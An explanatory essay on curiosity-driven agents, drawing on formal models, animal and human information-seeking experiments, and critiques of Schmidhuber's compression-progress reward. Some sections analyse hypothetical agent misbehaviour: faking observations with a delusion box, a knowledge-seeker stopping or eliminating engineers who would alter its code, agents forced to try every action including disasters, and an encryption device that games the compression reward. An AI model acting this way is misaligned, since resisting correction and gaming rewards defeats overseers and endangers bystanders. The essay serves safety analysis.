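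*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduces Inq, an agent that pursues rewards but sometimes explores to gain information. Inq considers exploratory "expeditions" of every length and is more likely to follow those it expects to yield more information, though longer expeditions have a lower maximum probability. It reconsiders at every step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would repeatedly ruin its performance. Inq starts with finite uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. The paper uses this limit to prove that Inq's probability of exploring falls towards zero, while its performance approaches the best possible.

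The limit doesn't apply if the agent's starting beliefs have infinite entropy. This can happen when the list of hypotheses is endless. Suppose the agent sorts its hypotheses into groups:

| Group | Probability of the group | Equally likely hypotheses in it | Bits needed to find the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 256 | 8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 16 |

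The table continues in the same way forever. In each row, the probability times the number of bits is 1, so every group adds 1 bit to the average, and the average is infinite. To avoid this kind of problem, Cohen and colleagues make complex worlds slightly less probable than usual. Their starting weights are proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), where ε is a small positive number, which guarantees that the entropy is finite.

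Even an agent with infinite entropy may not stay curious forever. One of its hypotheses is true, and that hypothesis started with some probability p. Becoming certain of it takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is finite. The entropy is the average of this quantity over all the hypotheses, and it is infinite only because the agent considers some improbable worlds that would take extremely long to learn.

The limit also doesn't apply to quantities that can take any value in a range. Suppose a coin may be bent, and its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The agent can always estimate the chance more precisely, but it learns more and more slowly. The first 100 tosses provide about 2.7 bits of information about the coin. The next 9,900 provide about 3.3 bits, and so do the 990,000 after that. Similarly, when the information-seeking agent had discovered most of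 the maze, it was still gaining a little information from squares it had already visited, because it kept refining its estimates for them.

By the same reasoning, an agent can't learn more about a single subject, such as a clock, than the entropy of its beliefs about it, and it may lose interest sooner if it can work out the rest from other clocks. So an agent that values only information gain has no permanent interest in anything it can fully understand, which would include people if it could fully understand them. Its interest need not decline steadily, though. Orseau thought the 2013 agent would not spend too long on one source of information and might explore elsewhere before coming back.

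### Agents that can fake their own observations

An agent in the real world will probably be able to tamper with what it sees, for example by reprogramming the hardware that gives out its rewards. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) represent this with an imaginary "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. They compare what four kinds of agent would do with one.

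| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward signal among its observations | Sets the signal to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Its chance of reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Fakes the observations that count as success |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Shows itself a predictable sequence |
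| Knowledge-seeking | How many possible worlds it can rule out | Does not use the box consistently |

The reinforcement learner will use the box even before it is sure the box exists. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and let r be the reward it expects if the box exists and the learner doesn't use it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Trying the box has an expected reward of at least P, because a working box gives a reward of 1. Ignoring the box has an expected reward of at most P × r + (1 − P). Trying the box is therefore better once P is above 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is one half.

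The knowledge-seeker prefers histories that had a low probability under its starting beliefs, because these rule out the most worlds. The delusion box, which lets the agent fake its own observations, can't help much with this. The agent wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the program will do to its observations. Faking them can teach it at most that its world contains a delusion box. To learn what else is in that world, it has to observe it without the box.

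Orseau told Muehlhauser that knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake achieving this way, though he wasn't certain. The argument about knowledge is convincing, but the comparison with other goals is less fair. The goal-seeking agent chooses the box because Ring and Orseau define its goal entirely in terms of its observations. Aslanides suggests in *AIXIjs* that a designer could in principle make an agent care about objective states of the world instead. Such an agent might not want the box, just as a mother who wants her child to be safe doesn't want a drug that would make her believe it.

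Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and support them with "arguments" because many of the arguments are not rigorous proofs. Their claim about the knowledge-seeker covers a version that plans with full knowledge of its world, and they expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly. Their agent is the kind that seeks entropy, and Orseau later admitted that its possible addiction to noise could also count as self-delusion.

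The paper then lets the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, so the agent can in effect die. For comparison, Ring and Orseau add an agent whose only goal is to keep its code unchanged. In some environments it stops exploring, because once it suspects an action will get its code deleted, it never tries that action again. Under certain conditions, a reinforcement learner that has a delusion box and already knows its world behaves exactly like this survival agent, because it can get the maximum reward at every step as long as nothing changes its code.

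The prediction-seeker also wants to survive, but it can't watch for threats while it uses the box to feed itself predictable observations. If it looks at the real world, it makes prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker has to protect its code as well, since it could not otherwise go on choosing actions intelligently. The threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous", but it can't be content with surviving, because it learns nothing new by staying intact.

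Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers intended. Saying that an agent behaves as intended is a much weaker claim than saying it would be safe for people. The paper mentions humans only to compare the agents' use of the delusion box with drug use.

Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent could find safety "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment". They don't apply this to the knowledge-seeker, but it would presumably have the same options. Engineers who want to correct its code are part of the environment that could modify it. If it expected their changes to make it learn less, it would have a reason to stop the engineers, and no objection to eliminating them unless it expected to learn more with them around.

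### Agents that must try everything

The agents in the delusion-box paper can lose their ability to act if they are careless. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that some reward-seeking agents will eventually lose this ability because they explore so thoroughly. These agents are "asymptotically optimal", which means that in every world a computer could simulate, they eventually do as well as possible from the position they have reached.

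The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", which is a way to get almost the maximum reward forever. If both assumptions hold, then with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event is inaccessible, roughly, if the agent will never again have a recognisable opportunity to bring it about. The result is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average over time, since each event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

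The event in the paper's title is the agent's destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if it can no longer get itself destroyed, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before that became impossible.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose an agent pulls a lever a thousand times with no good result and then never pulls it again. In some possible world that matches everything the agent has seen, one more pull would bring perfect rewards forever. The agent would miss those rewards, so it isn't optimal in every world. An agent that is optimal in every world must therefore keep trying every course of action in every kind of situation that keeps coming up. If one of these has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and that chance keeps falling with further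 attempts.

One of the authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't try it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on a lot.

The paper discusses three agents that are optimal in this sense, at least on average over time. The theorem's conclusion applies to all three, even if there is a heaven. Two of them, Inq and BayesExp, explore by seeking information gain, as the 2013 knowledge-seeking agent does.

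Cohen and colleagues focus on what happens to the agent. But the theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's record of its actions and observations, so we can infer that it also covers disasters for bystanders. If an agent had to try everything and could open the valves of a chemical plant, it would eventually open them. A disaster still isn't certain, since people might lock the agent up first, or another of its experiments might destroy it. We also can't tell from the theorem how long any of this would take.

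Developers don't have to build agents that are optimal in every world, and AIXI isn't. Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that sensibly gives up. At each step, it can take a certain reward of 0.5 or try an option that might give 1. That option gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and there is a 50 per cent chance that it never gives anything. Each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. At the start, one try is worthwhile because it raises the agent's expected result from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the option will ever give a reward is below 1 per cent, and the agent never tries again. It may be wrong about the option, but it avoids the danger of trying everything.

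The paper also proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor, who could be a person, choose its actions. Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

### Why avoiding traps is not the same as avoiding harm

The information-seeking agent seems more careful than the agents that try everything. Orseau and colleagues show that it avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. If an agent is stuck somewhere and sees the same thing whatever it does, it has nothing more to learn, so going there has no value to it. They also show that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, so it might not have to cause a flood to learn what a flood does.

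This is compatible with the theorem about curiosity and the cat. An agent that has to be optimal in every possible world can't rule out any action. The information-seeking agent only maximises its expected information, given its current beliefs, so it can skip an experiment if it expects to learn more by doing so.

But that depends on the agent having other things to learn. Suppose one experiment would teach it 5 bits and then destroy it, while safe observations would teach it 1 bit each. An agent that plans several steps ahead will make the safe observations first and leave the fatal experiment for last, while one that looks only one step ahead will run the fatal experiment at once. Even the agent that plans ahead will run it once no safe observations are left, because it can gain 5 bits and would give up no other information. An agent with finite uncertainty could well reach that point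 if it lived long enough.

The result about traps also concerns only the agent's own future. If the agent poisoned a lake, the fish would die, but the agent could go on learning, perhaps by studying the effects of the poison. It would have a reason to spare the fish only if it expected to learn more from them alive. Orseau and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from the agent having no goal except learning.

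### What ideal agents can show about real ones

Nobody could run these agents in their ideal form. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that if a knowledge-seeking agent plans only a finite number of steps ahead, a computer program can approach a strategy that is as close to the best as we like. But the program keeps revising its answer, and we can never tell whether the current version is close enough. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal model is useless unless a program can approximate it at least this well.

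Practical versions have to be much simpler. Aslanides and colleagues calculate that a six-by-six maze with just two kinds of square has almost 70 billion possible layouts, too many hypotheses for an agent to hold in memory. Their agents therefore considered far fewer possibilities and usually planned only six steps ahead.

The ideal models show that an agent can be extremely capable and have no goal except knowledge, so nothing about intelligence rules out the kind of AI that Musk wants. They provide no evidence that training would produce such an AI, because Orseau wrote the goal into his agent's utility function, just as programmers wrote the definition of winning into Stockfish.

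Some of the results also depend on the agents having unlimited computing power. An ideal agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so it can't learn anything by thinking. A person can know all the rules of chess and still spend a lifetime learning to play well. Real AI systems can also learn by thinking, and a reward for compression progress would give them credit for new regularities they found in old observations. A real AI could therefore stay interested in a subject after it had seen all the relevant evidence. It could also lose interest much too early if it didn't know how much was left to learn.

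The models also assume that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. A real agent might have no hypothesis that fits, and it could become confident in a wrong one and stop looking. Apart from the second half of the delusion-box paper, most of this work also puts the agent's mind outside the world it acts on, where nothing can damage or alter it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that this makes the theory easier but is untrue of any program running on a real computer.

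In these models, people are part of the environment, and the agent values them only for what it can learn by observing them. This doesn't depend on the models' idealisations, so a computable agent with the same goal would value people in the same way.

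## Experiments on animals and people

Orseau designed his agents to seek knowledge, so their goal was known from the start. With pigeons and people, experimenters have to infer what their subjects want from what they choose and what they will give up to get it.

The hard part of these experiments is making sure the information is useless. In the usual design, a subject picks one of two options and then waits some seconds for a reward. The size of the reward, or whether it comes at all, is random. One option immediately gives a signal that reveals the outcome, and the other gives an uninformative signal. The subject sees the signal only after choosing, so it can't use the information to get more reward. If it still prefers the informative option, the experimenters can attach a penalty to that option and see whether the subject keeps choosing it.

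The idea goes back to pigeons that a psychologist named Wyckoff tested around 1951, as Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues (2022), in *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, recount. For some periods, pecking a white key brought food every 30 seconds, and for others it brought nothing. When a pigeon stepped on a pedal, the key turned red in the good periods and green in the bad ones. The pigeons learned to step on the pedal, though doing so brought no food. (The information wasn't quite useless, since a pigeon could save itself some pecking when the key was green.)

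Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, tested whether two rhesus macaques would seek information that couldn't change their reward. A monkey chose one of two coloured targets by looking at it, and a few seconds later got a big or small drink of water. Both sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. One colour was followed by a shape that showed which drink was coming, and the other by a random shape. After a few days, one monkey chose the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time and the other almost always.

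The monkeys might have used the information to get ready to drink, for instance by tensing their cheeks. So in a second task, they always saw an informative shape well before the water came, and chose only whether to see it at once or after a delay. They preferred to see it at once. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys switched their choices too.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka also recorded 47 neurons that they presumed to release dopamine, a chemical that helps the brain learn from rewards. Such neurons fire in bursts when an animal's prospects turn out better than it expected. The recorded neurons responded to news of a big drink, but many also responded to the target that promised information, before the monkey knew anything about the drink. The response was stronger in the monkey with the stronger preference for information. The monkeys did not have to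 give up any water for the information in this experiment, so even a slight preference for it could have produced their choices. In later experiments, monkeys gave up some of their water for it.

### Birds that give up most of their food

Pigeons and starlings give up much more reward for information. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* describes the standard task for pigeons. The informative option gives food 20 per cent of the time, and the bird sees at once whether food will come. The other option gives food 50 per cent of the time, but the bird must wait ten seconds to find out. Hungry pigeons often prefer the informative option.

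The birds in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons* roughly followed the odds when there were no signals, so being bad at judging odds doesn't seem to explain their behavior. With signals, they earned just over half as much food, an average of 51.2 rewards compared with 91.5 without signals.

In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (2015), Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik gave six starlings the same choice, then made the informative option worse and worse. The other option gave food half the time throughout.

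| Chance of food with the informative option | Food lost by always choosing it | What the starlings chose |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | The informative option 99.9% of the time |
| 15% | 70% | No change |
| 10% | 80% | No change |
| 5% | 90% | The informative option about 75% of the time |
| 0% | 100% | Mostly the other option |

The birds varied so much at 5 per cent that the preference there could be due to chance. They also knew what the signals meant. When they could choose directly between the signals, they preferred the one for certain food to the one for a 50 per cent chance of food, and the 50 per cent signal to the one for no food.

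Animals don't always choose information over other benefits. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, pigeons preferred an option that shortened their wait over one that gave them information. They were indifferent between information and a higher chance of food.

These experiments measure a desire for early news about one's own reward, which is much narrower than a desire for knowledge. After ten seconds, the bird knows the outcome of either option, because it has either been fed or not. The 20 per cent option has an entropy of 0.72 bits and the 50 per cent option has an entropy of 1 bit, so a bird that wanted as many bits as possible would choose the 50 per cent option, which also gives more food. The starlings preferred the 20 per cent option, which gave them less food and fewer bits but delivered the bits ten seconds earlier. A bird that wanted information gain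 would have no reason to prefer either option once it had learned how they worked, since another signal would teach it nothing new about the apparatus.

### People who pay in money and pain

Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, gave people a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal chance. While they waited for the result, they watched five cards turn over one at a time. In one set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. The other set was random. The informative set cost 0, 1, 3 or 5 cents, deducted from any winnings.

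The lottery was worth 10 cents on average, and a 5-cent price for information came to 2.5 cents on average because only winners paid. People who care only about money should never pay for the information. The 40 people in the first experiment bought less of it as the price rose, but bought some at every price. Overall, they gave up only about 2.9 per cent of their possible winnings. Another 40 people in a second experiment were slightly less interested in the information when the cards turned over more slowly.

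A few cents may not be much of a sacrifice, so in *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would accept pain in exchange for information. They attached a heating device to the forearms of 40 volunteers and found the temperatures that each person rated as low, moderate and high pain, which averaged 38.3, 42.0 and 45.8°C. The volunteers then watched coin flips. The two sides of the coin were worth different numbers of points, but the volunteers didn't know which side was worth which. They could find out by accepting the heat. If they refused, they never learned what they had won on that flip, though the points still counted towards their total.

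The volunteers accepted even high pain in nearly half of the trials. They were more willing when the average prize was larger and when the two prizes were further apart. Refusing didn't shorten the wait, so some may have accepted the pain to make the coin flip more interesting. Still, this experiment comes closer than the bird experiments to showing a desire for knowledge, because volunteers who refused the pain never learned the result of that flip.

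People also spend time finding out how a past choice could have turned out. In *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*, 38 people played a game in which they banked money by pumping up a balloon without bursting it. After each round, they could wait to find out how far they could have pumped the balloon. They chose to wait in 52 per cent of the rounds in which they banked money and 40 per cent of those in which the balloon burst. By waiting, they would usually learn how much money they had missed.

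### Four explanations and the tests between them

There are four main explanations for these choices. Information might be rewarding in itself, like food. The subject might want good news, which it can enjoy while it waits. It might want relief from uncertainty. Or it might be following a habit that helps in nature, where early information is usually useful. The habit explanation is about where the preference came from, so it could be true alongside any of the others.

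The difference matters for the claim that agents seek information for its own sake. If someone wants to know a result only because suspense is unpleasant, a pill that removed the suspense would work just as well. The information would then have instrumental value as a way to end the suspense, even though they can't act on it.

Experimenters can test the good-news explanation by removing one of the signals. Suppose a tone means that food is coming and silence means that it isn't. Silence is then as informative as a second tone. An animal that wants information should like this arrangement as much as the reverse, in which a tone means no food and silence means food. An animal that wants good news should care only about the tone for food. Ajuwon, Ojeda and colleagues report that in older experiments, pigeons did not keep working for signals when the only signal was for no food. The pigeons'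 preference for signals also wasn't strongest when food was most uncertain. Both results favour the good-news explanation over a desire for information.

The results for people are different. Van Lieshout, Traast and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity or savouring?*, used lotteries in which people could win or lose money. People were more curious about gains than about losses, as the good-news explanation predicts. But greater uncertainty also made them more curious, and this was equally true when they could only lose. The researchers concluded that people have two separate drives, one to reduce uncertainty and one to hear good news. The balloon game also suggests that people want more than good news, though the players may have thought that knowing one balloon's limit would help them with the next.

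The evidence that people seek information for relief from uncertainty is weaker than it looks. Bennett and colleagues found that a model in which people dislike prolonged uncertainty fitted 37 of their 40 participants better than a model in which people care only about money. But the money-only model gives no value to useless information, so almost any model that gives it some value would have fitted better. *Uncertainty increases curiosity, but decreases happiness* provides more direct evidence. It found that people were more curious and less happy when a lottery was more uncertain, but the effect on happiness was the same whether or not they knew they would see the result. If expecting an answer doesn't make uncertainty easier to bear, the link between discomfort and curiosity may not be simple. Anxiety may be part of that link. Bode and colleagues found that more anxious volunteers were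 more often willing to accept low pain in exchange for information, though anxiety made no such difference at higher levels of pain.

Vasconcelos and colleagues make a good case for habit. Suppose a bird hunts two kinds of prey, and a full chase takes ten seconds. It catches the first kind 20 per cent of the time, but it can see immediately when the prey will escape and gives up. In ten attempts, it spends 20 seconds chasing and catches two, or one every ten seconds. It catches the second kind half the time but can't tell in advance which will escape, so ten attempts take 100 seconds and yield five catches, or one every 20 seconds. The bird therefore catches the first kind twice as fast. Even if it caught only 10 per cent of the first kind, it would still make one catch every ten seconds, because it would spend only ten seconds chasing in ten attempts.

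This would explain why the starlings barely responded when the informative option got worse. In the laboratory they had to wait the full ten seconds even after bad news, so a preference that would help them in the wild made them lose most of their food. The calculation leaves out the time spent finding prey, but Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that birds ignore that time when they choose between two options in front of them. Their explanation also predicts that late information has little value. When the signal came just before the outcome, the starlings no longer preferred the worse option.

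In the preprint *Why do we seek information about the future?*, Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026) generalise this idea. They argue that valuing useless information is well suited to solving several problems humans and animals face in natural environments, so organisms may value information because it helps them in many ways. In *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, Bari and Gershman (2025) suggest that the information in these experiments may not be completely useless, since knowing what is coming can help people plan ahead.

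### The goldfish that didn't care

If the preference for information came from simple reward learning, which vertebrates share, it should appear in fish. *Do goldfish like to be informed?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) tested eight goldfish. Both options gave food half the time after five seconds, so choosing the informative one didn't change how much food the fish could expect. Each fish made more than 500 choices over 30 days, and on average the fish developed no preference. They stayed near the feeder when the signal meant food was coming and swam away when it meant no food, which shows that they had learned the signals.

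The researchers take this as evidence that learning by reward isn't enough to produce the preference, and that some birds and mammals may have evolved a separate interest in information. They also warn that eight fish may be too few and five seconds too short.

When the fish could choose between the signals, they avoided the one for no food but were indifferent between the one for certain food and the one for a 50 per cent chance. The informative option therefore showed them a signal they avoided half the time, and otherwise one they liked no better than the signal for a 50 per cent chance. A fish that cared only about good and bad news would have no reason to prefer that option. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the good-news explanation in birds, but it shows that an animal can learn from rewards without learning to seek information about them.

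### When people would rather not know

People also turn down information that would help them. Rea's *Information Avoidance* gives the examples of dieters who don't look up the calories in a dessert and people at high risk of a disease who skip screening. Someone who skips an expensive test may only want to save money. We can be more confident that she is avoiding the result if the test is free, or if she gives something up to skip it.

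Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), in *Information Avoidance*, reviewed research in economics, psychology and other fields and concluded that people sometimes avoid information even when it is useful and free and gives no one else an advantage over them. Golman and colleagues argue that knowledge can itself make people better or worse off. Good's theorem doesn't cover this effect, as the spoiled crime novel showed. Doctors see such avoidance often enough that Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, call it a growing concern.

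It is less clear what people are avoiding. Some earlier research suggested that they avoid results that would oblige them to act. *Physical health mindsets and information avoidance* tested this in two studies with an online calculator for the risk of prediabetes. Some participants learned beforehand that a high score would mean further tests with a doctor, but they were generally no more likely than the others to avoid their score. About one in six participants failed a question checking whether they had understood this, so the result isn't very secure.

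People will sometimes accept pain to learn the result of a trivial coin flip, and sometimes decline a free test for a serious disease. Refusing the more important fact would be hard to explain if they had a simple appetite for information. It makes more sense if they have some desire to resolve uncertainty and also care a lot about what the answer is likely to be.

### Curiosity when nothing is at stake

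Most of what we call curiosity has nothing to do with lotteries. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed that people are curious when something prompts several conflicting responses in them, such as different answers to a question. *The Curious U* gives his theory as a formula:

curiosity ∝ average strength of the responses × their entropy

Suppose a novice has 16 guesses, each with a strength of 0.1. Their entropy is 4 bits, so her curiosity is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Someone who knows the subject better has four guesses, each with a strength of 0.5. Their entropy is 2 bits, so her curiosity is 0.5 × 2 = 1. An expert has one answer and no uncertainty, so her curiosity is zero, which makes the person with intermediate knowledge the most curious of the three.

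The economist George Loewenstein, who co-wrote the review on avoidance, reached a similar conclusion with his information-gap theory. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* explains that, in this theory, people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. Someone who knows almost nothing about a subject can't see what is missing, and someone who knows nearly everything has little left to find out. People stop being curious about a question when they get the answer.

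Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, found something similar in monkeys that got no reward. Japanese macaques played a touchscreen game in which two buttons made a puppet appear, and the buttons differed in how random the puppet's location was. When the difference was large enough to notice, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the button with moderate randomness, whether the other button was more or less predictable. An entropy-seeking agent would always have chosen the more random button. This is better evidence of curiosity than the experiments with water, because the monkeys couldn't have been hoping to learn that a drink was coming. But it doesn't show that they wanted to learn how the puppet moved, since they may just have enjoyed moderate surprise.

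Curiosity also competes with other desires. In *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026), 419 people in three experiments rated how curious they were about questions such as trivia. When an answer would take more time and effort to get, they were less likely to seek it but said they were just as curious. So people who don't look something up may still want to know it.

### From evolution to training

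Together, the experiments make it likely that evolution has produced some creatures that value information partly for itself. The evidence is strongest for people, who want to resolve uncertainty even about losses. Pigeons may seek information mostly because they like good news. Both people and pigeons seek some information and not other information, and most of the evidence concerns information about the subject's own rewards.

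Curiosity in animals gives some reason to expect it in machines. Evolution kept traits that helped animals survive and reproduce, much as training keeps behavior that earns reward. Intelligence doesn't require curiosity, but animals show that a process that selects only for results can produce it.

But animals are weak evidence about how often this happens. The mammals and birds in these experiments are related, and their ancestors all had to find food without knowing what information they would need next season. A pigeon that learns something useless today may benefit from it later. An AI that trains on separate tasks and gets no reward for what it learns outside them has less to gain from idle learning. If the goldfish result holds up, it suggests that an animal can learn from rewards without developing an appetite for information. Evolution also determined what animals find rewarding,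 whereas developers choose what to reward in their machines and can include information or leave it out.

Even if training reproduced in an AI what experimenters found in pigeons and monkeys, the AI might not be curious in the way a scientist is. The closest equivalent to a monkey that wants to know the size of its next drink would be an AI that wants to know early how its work will be scored.

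## Experiments on machines rewarded for curiosity

Engineers can write curiosity directly into a machine's reward. Schmidhuber described learning systems with a curiosity reward in 1990, and researchers have built many more since. These systems are not evidence that curiosity arises on its own, because their designers rewarded them for it. But they are a useful test of Musk's plan, because they show what an agent does once it has learned to score well on a formula for curiosity.

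### A reward for every bit saved

The most ambitious formula is compression progress, which Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, sets out in detail. His agent stores everything it has seen and done. It also has a compressor, a program that looks for regularities in this history so that it can store the history in fewer bits. Whenever the compressor improves, the agent gets a reward:

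reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

Here C is the number of bits the history takes up. Both compressors have to work on the same history, because otherwise each new observation would make the history longer and reduce the agent's reward.

Suppose the agent has seen 1,000 bits that look random, so its compressor stores them one by one. Then it finds a 50-bit rule that generates all of them. The reward is 1,000 − 50 = 950. If the agent goes back over the same bits the next day, its compressor already has the rule, so they still take up 50 bits and the reward is zero.

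Schmidhuber's larger example is Newton's law of gravity, which takes only a few symbols to write and saves many bits in any record of falling apples. Einstein's theory saved more bits by explaining cases where Newton's predictions were slightly off.

An agent earns little of this reward in two opposite situations. In the dark, it can soon predict everything it sees, so there is nothing left to compress. In front of white noise, it can never compress what it sees. It earns the most from data that looks irregular but has a pattern it can still learn. Schmidhuber compares this to how people choose songs. They don't want one they have just heard ten times in a row, or one so strange that it sounds like noise.

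He thinks the same drive explains science, art, music and jokes. His evidence is mostly informal. While he was learning to juggle, he noticed an idiotic grin on his face whenever he improved, and he later saw the same grin on his small daughter when she managed to stand up.

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber adds a curiosity reward to an external reward for doing what the designers want. He recommends building curiosity in as a means to other goals, because external rewards are often rare and an agent with limited computing power would waste a lot of it discovering for itself that curiosity is useful. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help the agent later, and deliberately ignores the possibility that curiosity could harm it.

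### The exchange at the Singularity Summit

Schmidhuber presented the theory in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009) blogged about the talk live. Schmidhuber described a robot that is bored in a dark room and finds more to discover in music, and an artist who he said could draw Barack Obama's face in five lines. The blogger was not convinced that compression was the essence of creativity. He offered a Jackson Pollock painting as a counterexample, since people admire the painting itself and not the simple equations that may lie behind it.

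Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised a more serious objection from the audience. He described the exchange in a 2016 talk at Stanford, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* reproduces in abridged form. By his account, Schmidhuber had proposed that an AI needs only one goal, to increase the compression of the data it gets from its environment. Schmidhuber expected such an AI to do science and make art, because both improve compression. Yudkowsky agreed that science does, but said the AI could improve compression much more with a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key.

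We can work out how much better. The device starts with a million 1s, which is about as regular as data can be. It scrambles them with a random 256-bit key and shows the agent the result. The result looks like a million coin tosses to the agent, which needs a million bits to store it. Then the device shows the key. The agent can now replace the whole stream with the key, the unscrambling program and the instruction "a million 1s". Suppose the program and the instruction take 5,000 bits.

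| | Old compressor | New compressor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,000,256 bits | 5,256 bits | 995,000 |
| Each later round, with a new key | 1,000,256 bits | 256 bits | 1,000,000 |

The extra 256 bits are the key, which the old compressor has to store along with the stream. In later rounds the agent already has the unscrambling program, so it only has to add the new key.

Discovering the rule that shrank 1,000 bits to 50 earned the agent a reward of 950, but only once. The agent would need more than a thousand discoveries of that size to match one round with the device, and it can play any number of rounds. In each round it learns a random key that it will never use again.

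The agent can't undermine the game by guessing the key, even once it understands exactly how the device works, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. Trying them all at a billion billion per second would take more than 10⁵¹ years.

Ring and Orseau argue that a knowledge-seeking agent gains little from a delusion box because it wrote the box's program itself. Their argument doesn't apply to the encryption device, which picks its key where the agent can't see it, so the agent can build the device and still be surprised by the output. The agent isn't cheating, because it finds a much shorter description of what it saw, which is what the formula rewards.

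MIRI's transcript doesn't include any answer from Schmidhuber, so only one side of the exchange is on record, and Yudkowsky may have made Schmidhuber's position sound simpler than it was. The New Atlantis mentions no proposal about what an AI should want, and Schmidhuber's paper treats curiosity as an addition to other rewards. But the objection follows from the formula, whatever he said that day, and it also applies when the agent has other goals. In one version Schmidhuber simply adds the curiosity reward to the other rewards, so a device that earns a million bits a round could easily outweigh everything else unless the designers scaled the curiosity reward down.

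Yudkowsky used the story to argue that an AI may satisfy a goal in a way that would never have occurred to the person who proposed it. That person thinks of a few things that would satisfy the goal, and these tend to be things they already like. An AI searches a much larger set of possibilities for the one that satisfies it best.

### Whether a better compressor escapes the problem

In *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010), the computer scientist Moshe Looks examines a similar objection by Steve Rayhawk. In Looks's account, Rayhawk's agent uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short "seed" into a long sequence that looks random. The agent generates 2ⁿ bits from an n-bit seed, then looks up the seed and replaces the sequence with the seed. Adding one bit to the seed doubles the length of the sequence, so the agent can make the reward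 arbitrarily large. Looks remarks that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting.

He then shows that the size of the problem depends on how the agent measures compression. A 40-bit seed, for example, gives a sequence of about 1.1 trillion.

| How the agent measures the size of its history | Reward for learning the seed |
|---|---|
| Length of the shortest program, however long it runs | 0 bits |
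| Length of the program plus the logarithm of its running time | About 5 bits |
| What it can store in practice, if it can't try every seed | About 1.1 trillion bits |

The first row is zero because the agent can find the seed without being told it. It can store the first few dozen bits of the sequence and a program that tries every seed until one reproduces those bits. Together, these take up about as much space as the seed. The program is slow, but this measure doesn't include running time.

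On the second measure, slowness carries a small penalty. Trying all the seeds takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, and producing the sequence from a known seed takes about 2ⁿ. The logarithms of these differ by log₂ n, which is 5.3 bits for a 40-bit seed. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky's device would yield more, roughly 240 bits a round, because finding a 256-bit key takes so much longer than unscrambling a million bits. That is far less than a million bits a round, but the supply never runs out.

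Neither measure helps much in practice. Looks points out that Schmidhuber meant his principle for agents with limited computing power, which can't try every seed. The objection is therefore strongest against AIs that people could actually build.

Looks suggests weighting the reward by the kind of data. Compressing a pseudorandom sequence would earn nothing, while compressing what is in books or pictures of faces would earn something. This would stop Rayhawk's agent. But the weights would then determine much of what the agent seeks, which curiosity was supposed to do, and the designers would have to get them right. An agent might still earn reward from a device that scrambled pictures of faces. And if an AI with such weights took an interest in people, it would be because its designers had chosen weights that favored data about people.

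Looks also doubts that people maximise compression progress. People value immediate rewards much more than slightly later ones, so they rush through the easy part of an experience and tire of it. He thinks the art people find most rewarding is designed to prevent this, even if a more patient viewer could learn more from something else.

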